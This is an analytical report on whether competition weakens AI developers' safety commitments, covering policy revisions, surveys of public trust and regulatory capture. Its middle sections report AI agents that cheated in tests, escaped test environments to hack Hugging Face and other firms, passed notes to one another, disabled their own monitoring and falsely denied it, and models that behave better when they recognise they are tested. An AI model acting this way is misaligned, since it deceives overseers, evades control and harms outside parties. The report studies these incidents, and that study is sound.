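The clause follows the logic of Polborn's model, in which a strict developer adds no danger by loosening its restrictions to match the most reckless one. Suppose three developers score 8, 8 and 3 out of 10 for caution. If both careful developers had such a clause, each could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third. That would be harmless only if all the danger came from the least careful developer. If every lax developer adds its own chance of an accident, the overall risk would be much higher. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule this out,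 but OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the condition has been met.

The 2025 revision also covered some kinds of autonomy better than others. OpenAI listed AI self-improvement, which covers an automated AI researcher, among the capabilities that can trigger required safeguards. It put long-range autonomy and the ability to replicate, which matter more for unattended agents and ownerless AI, in a research category with no required safeguards, saying they did not yet meet its criteria. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* does include risk tiers for loss of control.

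The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The shorter reviews could reflect haste, but OpenAI was also automating many of its tests, so they weren't necessarily worse.

### How Anthropic's pause pledge disappeared

Anthropic has revised its equivalent document more often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) logs every revision since 2023, and the most relevant ones follow.

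| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Pledged to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind | To push its own staff and encourage rivals to do the same |
| October 2024 | Allowed six months between full rounds of tests instead of three; an early ability to replicate now led to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Frequent tests left too little time to improve them; early replication abilities did not need the stronger safeguards |
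| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next level of danger in advance | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders at its third safety level | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger at that level |
| February 2026 | Dropped the pause pledge; added regular risk reports and public safety goals | Rivals might not pause, governments had done little, and tests gave unclear answers |
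| July 2026 | Narrowed its definition of automated AI research; limited the least censored risk reports to a group of at least 200 staff | The definition had proved hard to apply, and a growing company needed more secrecy |

Most of the early changes look like a company learning from experience. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Both mistakes could have happened without pressure from competitors.

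The May 2025 change is more suspicious, because Anthropic relaxed the security standard in the same month it first applied the standard to a model. Its explanation is still plausible. The standard mainly concerned people who might use a model to make biological weapons, and they were more likely to trick the public version than to recruit an Anthropic engineer. The change could have been sensible, convenient for Anthropic, or both.

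Anthropic's revision of February 2026 is the clearest evidence of competition in the record, because the company itself cited competition as a reason for it. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

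Anthropic gave up the pledge before any rival's recklessness had forced it to, and acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet happened.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons unrelated to its rivals. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the models were safe. But passing a test doesn't show that a model would help someone build a weapon, and stronger models were available by the time a long laboratory trial had finished. Some safeguards in the old policy might also have been impossible for one company to build. RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

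Competition explains why Anthropic chose to change its policy rather than wait, as the old policy required. A company with no competitors would have faced the same unclear tests and impossible safeguards, but it could have waited.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy and wasn't at Anthropic when it made the old commitments, thinks such specific promises were a mistake from the start. The research centre GovAI reacted rather negatively at first, but its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The real loss is in the future, because a pledge to pause matters most when a developer has the most to lose by pausing.

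### What Anthropic still promises

The new policy replaces the single pledge with three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every close competitor can make such a case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
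- If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay in a close race with a rival that is careless or whose precautions Anthropic can't assess. In the economic models, that is one of the most dangerous situations. It is also close to the situation in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were close together and kept their strongest AI models to themselves. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision with its leaders.

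The promise to match careful competitors is what a sensible player would offer in a trust dilemma. It could become valuable if outside inspectors gave each company good evidence about the others. The most tempting excuse for going ahead is that other developers already pose a danger. If Anthropic relies mainly on that justification, the policy requires approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

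The promises to delay apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, which are close to an automated AI researcher. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if overall AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic may be close to that line, since METR found its models improving at almost twice the historical rate. But METR measured benchmark tasks, while the policy refers to capabilities as a whole. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has crossed the line. Since July, it would not consider the speed criterion met if automation only kept progress steady while other sources of progress ran out.

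### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes an AI Safety Index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas, including transparency, governance and safety frameworks. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas. Coming first does not require a high grade, since the highest in the December 2025 edition was a C+. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 the industry as a whole failed on threats to human existence.

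Much of the index concerns what companies disclose and how they govern themselves, so a company that publishes detailed plans may outrank one that is just as careful but says little. Good grades on these measures don't guarantee good conduct either. The panel criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link between its technology and an American strike that killed about 120 girls at a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system and that a human had made the final decision.

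Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) adds that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Competition is an obvious possible cause when several rivals weaken their rules in the same period. But American politics had also turned against regulating AI, which would have made it easier for even a company with no rivals to weaken its rules. The index can't show whether competition or politics was responsible.

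The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security start-up Gray Swan, shows how often AI agents cheated in 25 test scenarios. These are the results for the three best-known companies' strongest models, along with the two worst overall.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
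| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two Google models were developed under the same leaders and competitive pressure, yet one cheated almost eight times as often as the other, so the developer can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation and to Google's line of faster, cheaper models. Google may spend less on safety training for cheap models because it has to compete on price, or smaller models may be harder to train well. Comparing models of similar size and age from each company would help show which explanation is right.

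A low score could also be misleading. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and they may behave better when they do. OpenAI has the best result in the tracker and also the longest published list of misbehaving agents. One likely reason is that Gray Swan tests finished products, while OpenAI's worst known incidents happened inside the company.

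### A safety question days before a release

In mid-February 2025, days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due out, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion.

According to a 2025 Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Amodei, Anthropic's testers, who were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California, set up in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. The testers offered to work through the night, finish within 72 hours and keep to the release date. Amodei replied that they would not do a good job that way and told them to take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic released it a little late, and Amodei called the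 delay "painful".

By this account, the safety staff themselves offered to rush, reacting to competition much as Hill and Stein's structural biologists did. The chief executive's willingness to miss a deadline was enough to correct this.

The case is limited evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a delay despite competition. The account comes largely from Amodei and Anthropic, the delay was short, and the test results were reassuring. The case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have waited six months if the tests had gone badly, and a year later the company dropped the pledge that would have required it to wait.

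### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment to cheat on one of OpenAI's internal evaluations. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the agents had passed notes to one another for months beforehand and had also breached a second company.

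Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost control of AI agents. It found that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. In a letter reprinted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that Meta had also reported an escape. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, mostly from May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). One agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the breach happened in June but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor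 and the incident as "completely unacceptable".

In two more recent cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in their tasks, with no worse motive, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

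These agents were still far from ownerless AIs, since at Hugging Face they broke out to get a better score rather than to support themselves. But they showed that an unattended agent can do serious things its owner neither wants nor notices.

### Running models with the safeguards off

In several of these incidents, the models were running without the protections that the public versions have. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said its models had been running without the usual safety monitoring or classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

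Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models inside AI companies often haven't gone through much safety testing. He called the missing safeguards "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but did not link them to any specific incident. He also warned that published safety tests might not reflect how the companies had used their models.

Even a company with no rivals would turn some safeguards off during testing, for good reason. Testers who want to know whether a model can hack a computer have to stop it from refusing to try, because otherwise they learn only that the refusal works.

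That reason doesn't apply to every protection, because testers can let a model attempt a dangerous task while still watching it closely in a sealed environment. In OpenAI's case, the environment wasn't fully sealed and the monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Both are ordinary engineering failures, and nothing in these accounts shows a manager choosing to skip a repair to beat Anthropic.

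Competition could still have contributed. A company in a race has less time to find out how good a new model is at hacking before building an environment to contain it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported escapes within a few months, which is equally consistent with a shared pressure to hurry and with engineers at all three underestimating the same new abilities. The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to examine internal records of what staff asked for and what managers refused.

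OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the breach is just as hard to interpret. The company may have discovered the breach late, since its monitoring had missed other incidents. Its lawyers may have been cautious. Or it may have feared losing customers to a rival, and only this explanation would make the delay an effect of competition. Knowing when OpenAI's staff first learned of the breach would narrow the possibilities.

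Whatever the cause of these incidents, the ordinary market offers little protection against them, because the victims were not customers who could stop buying a product. The incidents were milder versions of Trout's example of a model that escapes during testing.

Anthropic has since published more about what it does inside the company. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers some unreleased models and describes how the company reviews records of internal use, isolates models during tests and blocks some actions. This makes the problem easier to see, but most readers still have to take Anthropic's account on trust.

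### Staff who left and staff who stayed

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Coxon said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to their intended aims, then personally estimated the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Hubinger considers current models low-risk.

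By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

These statements are good evidence that informed people are worried, because employees who speak out risk their careers. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because a "broken" culture could mean that managers put speed before safety or that they ran the organization badly. People who resign in protest are also an unusual group, as are people who stay and own shares.

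In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where neither will slow down without some assurance that the other will too. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so they also had reason to worry about how investors would react.

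The doubts then spread from a few former employees to current staff. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training.

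Employees were also debating whether to keep future models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. This last point matters most for an automated AI researcher, which a company could use without ever releasing it to customers.

"Many" employees could still be a small share of two companies with thousands of staff. But the report matches what both companies have admitted about their incidents.

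In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, urged employees who prioritize safety to quit. If enough of them did, the companies would lose people they need to compete, as OpenAI nearly did in the 2023 staff revolt. But if only the most worried employees leave, their companies could become more reckless. Safety staff were able to raise the alarm about Claude 3.7 Sonnet because they still worked at Anthropic.

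In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a way for staff to put pressure on companies without leaving the industry. He says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this story and gives no figures. But it is at least plausible that competition could improve safety this way, because developers compete for researchers as hard as they compete for customers.

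### Models that companies restricted or held back

Developers have often limited who can use a model, or for what. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only approved organisations can use, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

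These measures cost money and annoy some customers, but they let a company release its model on time and keep most of the revenue. Much the same is true of the public safety goals that Anthropic adopted in place of its pause pledge. One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was worthwhile, and meeting it did not require Anthropic to slow down.

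Willingness to delay is a harder test, which OpenAI faced in August 2026. In 2025, the company had said it would "halt further development" of any model that reached its "critical" level of danger until strong safeguards were in place. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI treated its new model, Astra, as having reached that level, then locked it down and took extra precautions. But OpenAI had no interest in an extended pause, and Altman still intended to release Astra soon. By November, the company was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. The rule had some effect, but OpenAI itself judged when its safeguards were strong enough.

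Chinese developers have become more cautious, though from a low starting point. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis which found that developers published a safety report for only 3.6 percent (about 31) of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026.

More recently, Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests. DeepSeek hired an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages after security reviews. Precautions like these matter more for an open-weight model because nobody can recall it after its release.

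Alibaba kept its most powerful version closed. It may have done so out of caution, or because it can charge more for a model that nobody else can run. Thorbecke thinks the Chinese government's desire for control gives it a reason to restrain autonomous machines. If so, some Chinese restraint doesn't depend on whether American companies slow down.

The largest act of restraint so far came from Anthropic, which on 30 November 2026 paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei, the company's CEO, also disclosed a delay in training. He claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead many times.

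Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, whereas AI shares had fallen in September after several leaders called for a slowdown. Investors may have cared about safety, or they may have concluded that a model too dangerous to release must be very good. One day's trading is also poor evidence of what a long pause would cost.

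The pause also came at a convenient time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so it still had a new and highly rated model to sell. Anthropic will lose more from the pause if OpenAI or Google releases a clearly better model.

Anthropic did not make the pause a rule. It still listed the July policy as the current version on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), so its leaders can end the pause whenever they choose. Pausing general release does not by itself stop a company from using new models internally, where they could help build the next ones.

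## Why the public does not trust the developers

Most Americans do not trust AI companies to develop AI responsibly or to decide its future. On some measures, they trust the government, which would have to regulate those companies, even less. Both views were common before developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had escaped from tests, so the escapes cannot be the original cause of the distrust.

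### What the main surveys found

The largest survey was commissioned by one of the developers, Anthropic (2026), which had the polling company YouGov question 51,993 people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Fifteen percent said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. State and local government got 19 percent, the federal government and international bodies 20 percent each, and independent experts 43 percent.

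Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate distrust of companies like itself, although the results support the mandatory outside testing it has proposed. The sample is a bigger weakness, because YouGov's panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys online. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, excludes such polls from a comparison of American opinion because they can be badly wrong. In one of them, a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, put the same question to people it had recruited at random, 3 percent agreed. Anthropic's margin of error of 0.6 percentage points covers only chance. It doesn't account for ways volunteers may differ from the public, and surveying more volunteers would not remove those differences.

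In Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Fifty-nine percent said "not too much" or none, the same share as in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62 to 67 percent.

Gallup and Bentley University have asked every year since 2023, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (Bentley University, *Business in Society Report 2026*, 2026). The share answering "a lot" or "some" rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly*. In May 2026 it fell to 27 percent of 3,270 adults, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Among people aged 18 to 29 it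 fell from 30 to 20 percent. These results are only indirect evidence about trust in the developers, because the question covers any business that uses AI, including a bank that screens loan applications with it, as well as developers like OpenAI.

The most recent survey, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, also has one of the worst results. It found that 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 percent had a lot.

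### Parties and countries

The share of Americans who told Pew they lacked confidence in the companies was 59 percent in both 2024 and 2026, but only because the two parties moved in opposite directions. It fell from 60 to 53 percent among Republicans and rose from 59 to 65 percent among Democrats.

Company reputations show a similar split. Axios and the Harris Poll rank 100 of the most visible companies in America each year. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026, when it ranked 68th overall. Anthropic ranked 15th, with a partisan gap of 1 point. It had by then quarrelled with the Trump administration over military uses of Claude, which may have won over some Democrats who dislike the industry. Anthropic is also much less familiar to the public. Gottfried and colleagues found that 6 percent of adults used Claude and 44 percent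 used ChatGPT.

Some of this shift probably has little to do with how the developers behave. Between 2024 and 2026, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Over the same period, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 percent, while the Republican share fell from 70 to 61 percent. Opinions that depend on which party holds the presidency could reverse after the next election, even if the companies change nothing.

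Americans are unusually distrustful by international standards, although the best-known comparison measures trust in governments rather than developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. On average, 54 percent trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Singapore had the highest figure, 81 percent, and the United States the lowest, 31 percent.

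The closest equivalent for developers is a comparison of trust in ChatGPT. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses daily surveys by the polling company Morning Consult to calculate net trust, the percentage of people who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it. ChatGPT scored +80 in Nigeria, +73 in India, +18 in the United States and +3 in Canada. The United States ranked 21st of 28 countries. Neither comparison includes China, the only country besides the United States with several developers near the frontier.

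### How the wording changes the answer

The American score of +18 for ChatGPT and the 15 percent trust in AI companies seem hard to reconcile because the pollsters asked about different things.

| What pollsters asked Americans about | Source | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting AI companies to make decisions about AI | Anthropic, late 2025 | 15% do |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 24% have some or a lot |
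| Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 59% have little or none |
| Trusting AI companies to use AI responsibly | Laughlin, May 2026 | "No" leads "yes" by 14 points |
| Trusting ChatGPT to do the right thing | Laughlin, spring 2026 | "Yes" leads "no" by 18 points |

People seem able to trust AI products without wanting the companies that make them to set the rules for their use. Half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, but their confidence in the companies did not improve over the same period.

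Even whether people trust the government or the companies less depends on the wording of the question. In Pew's survey people had less confidence in the government, and Laughlin also found that they trusted it less than AI companies to use AI responsibly. But people favor the government when asked who should judge safety. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June who should generally have the final say in disputes over AI safety. Forty-nine percent chose the government, 15 percent chose AI companies, and the rest were unsure. Many Americans apparently expect the government to regulate badly but still prefer that it decide rather than the companies.

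Survey results also depend on which answers people can choose. In Gallup's survey, which let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 9 percent said it does more good. Quinnipiac offered only "more good" and "more harm", and 34 percent chose "more good". Roser compared five surveys that recruited people at random and found more negative views than positive ones in all of them, whatever the wording. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), however, found views almost evenly split in early October, with 46 percent favourable to AI and 45 percent unfavourable.

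Trust figures can also be low partly because some people have no opinion. Laughlin showed 1,048 adults a list of statements about AI companies, and 12 percent agreed that the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy. But only 28 percent agreed that untrustworthy people ran the companies. About three-quarters of Americans either didn't know Anthropic or had no opinion of it.

### Whether people have autonomous AI in mind

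When Pew asked people which technology first came to mind at the mention of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and 8 percent named robots or science fiction (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). When people say whether they trust AI companies, most are therefore probably thinking of something closer to a search engine than to an AI that runs a business alone.

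A few survey questions come close to the three kinds of autonomy. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that people are fairly comfortable with AI having a role but not with it making the final decision, so they would presumably want an unattended agent to ask for approval. In Verasight's survey, 43 percent were very concerned about AI speeding up the development of more powerful AI, which is roughly what an automated AI researcher would do. In the same survey, 46 percent were very concerned about AI that humans can no longer control or shut down, which an ownerless AI would be.

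These answers measure worry rather than distrust of a company, and they depend heavily on how the question is asked. When Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned. In Laughlin's survey, 20 percent of respondents picked the risk of ending civilisation from a list of sixteen complaints about AI companies.

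People also worry more about what other people will do with AI than about what AI will do on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which is compatible with Quinnipiac's result because CBS did not make respondents choose between the two. None of these surveys included a question about whether people would trust OpenAI to run an automated AI researcher, so the public's view on that is still unknown.

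### Reasons for the distrust

Profit is a common complaint but not the leading one. In Laughlin's list, 31 percent agreed that AI companies put profit before the public good, while 39 percent blamed their products for misinformation and 38 percent said they threatened jobs. Some of this is distrust of business in general. Gallup (2026) found that 41 percent of Americans trusted businesses to act in society's best interest, and eight in ten thought businesses had raised prices more than they needed to.

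Some industries are even less popular than AI. In Verasight's survey, 37 percent of respondents said AI companies do more harm than good, compared with 40 percent for oil and gas companies and 51 percent for social media companies. AI fares worse in Laughlin's ranking, where it is the tenth most distrusted of 198 kinds of brand, though the ranking counts only people who have heard of each brand.

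**Concentrated power** worries both the public and some of the industry's investors. Three in ten of Laughlin's respondents said AI companies had too much influence. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) also found that people disliked the companies and their leaders, and thought they had too much influence on lawmakers. Trust also depends strongly on income. People earning more than $100,000 a year trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly by 11 points, while those earning under $50,000 distrusted them by 22. This may be because richer people expect to own part of what AI produces, while poorer people expect to compete with it.

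**Broken promises** are the reason critics cite most easily, after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and OpenAI was late to warn Australia. But they explain less of the public's distrust than one might expect. Pew's figure was already 59 percent in 2024. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between Quinnipiac's polls in March and September 2026, yet the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives went from 55 to 53 percent. Most people may not have heard of the attack, or it may only have confirmed what they already believed.

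A lack of openness may have damaged public trust more than any single broken promise. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 76 percent said companies were not transparent enough about how they used AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Only 13 percent of Laughlin's respondents thought AI companies were upfront about the limits and risks of their products.

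Many people suspect that AI companies' warnings serve their business interests. When Verasight asked why AI companies had proposed rules for their own industry, 43 percent of respondents said the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9 percent said they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15 percent saw both motives equally, and a third weren't sure. The wording may have raised the 43 percent figure, because that answer included an explanation about blocking competition that many people would not have thought of, but the gap between the first two figures is still very large.

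Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, thinks the companies' finances add to public distrust. Anthropic's leaders believed their product might destroy humanity and were about to sell shares in the company for a record sum. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that American laboratories were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models cut into their business. However, their warnings began before that competition. OpenAI included a promise about racing in its 2018 charter, when it had no product to protect.

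### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they protect the industry instead. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic and OpenAI of attempting it. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley and the technology investor Gavin Baker have made related arguments.

The charge can hold even if the developers are sincere. Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere in proposing new rules, but that they "would be good for his business over the long-term". Sacks describes the two companies as a duopoly that leads in market share, revenue growth and capability, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, a Chinese summary of an interview. If everyone slows down together, the leaders stay ahead without having to earn it. Licences and tests add costs that a large company can easily afford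 and a start-up cannot. Safety rules that kept out Chinese open-weight models would remove the cheapest competition. Lawmakers are also more likely to believe someone who argues for these measures sincerely than someone who does so cynically.

Sacks adds that a company that really fears its own product can slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants the companies to do so without asking for anything in return. He would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, instead of government approval. He told CBS News that safety was the developers' own responsibility and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

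The companies' best reply is that a common rule would relieve the pressure on all of them to rush. A company that asks for such a rule may want to prevent an accident, not to keep out new competitors. One company slowing down by itself would achieve much less, as in Gan's scenario, and product liability is a limited substitute for a rule because it can't make a company pay more than it owns.

This reply shows that an innocent motive is possible, but it doesn't refute the charge. Gan's common rule maximises the laboratories' joint profits, which is also the aim of a cartel. The two sides disagree about whether the same agreement helps outsiders by reducing a real danger to them or harms them by mainly keeping prices high and newcomers out.

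A rule's design is therefore better evidence than its supporters' motives. Suppose the leading developer's AI scores 100 on some measure of capability, its closest rival's 90 and a start-up's 40.

- A rule that lets everyone gain at most 10 points a year preserves the leader's advantage. After a year the scores are 110, 100 and 50.
- A rule that stops anyone from passing 110 until they can show it is safe lets the others catch up, so it costs the leader its advantage.
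- A rule that makes every developer above 30 pay $50 million for tests barely affects the leader and could bankrupt the start-up.

A leader that supports the second rule is giving something up. One that supports only the third deserves the suspicion.

Anthropic's draft bill, which circulated in Congress in October 2026, shows how hard it is to get the details right. It defines a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A simple calculation supports his concern, since a start-up now at a tenth of the threshold would cross it in a little over three years if it doubled its computing every year. A threshold that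 rose with the frontier would fix this, and Anthropic could propose one with little loss of safety.

Safety advocates had the opposite complaint, that the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. This would be another kind of capture, in which a company writes a rule it can easily meet.

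The critics have interests as well. Gurley and Baker invest in technology companies, and Olson notes that the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft have embraced open-weight models, which strict rules might limit. Sacks makes a stronger point when he objects to companies asking for protection from lawsuits. Competitors that agree to slow down may need an exemption from antitrust law, which often forbids rivals from restricting output together, but they don't need an exemption from liability.

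### Whether outside checks can stand in for trust

A large majority of Americans want independent checks on AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 86 percent supported requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Verasight found that 89 percent favoured independent evaluation of the most powerful systems before deployment, though its question had no "not sure" option.

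Both leading developers have begun to give independent evaluators inside access. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and likened them to the examiners who work inside banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

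OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Having an evaluator inside a company is better than taking the company's word, because the evaluator can see models that customers never use. That access matters most for an automated AI researcher. Having METR at both companies could also help each trust the other, but both will share any blind spot METR has.

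The limits on publication could still hide a lot, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment did, and even a narrow redaction can remove the most important fact. Delays matter because models change quickly. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by almost 80 percent during a three-month delay, and the company may already have replaced the model described in the report by the time it is published.

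Bank examiners also work for regulators who can order a bank to change what it is doing, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation and has no such power.

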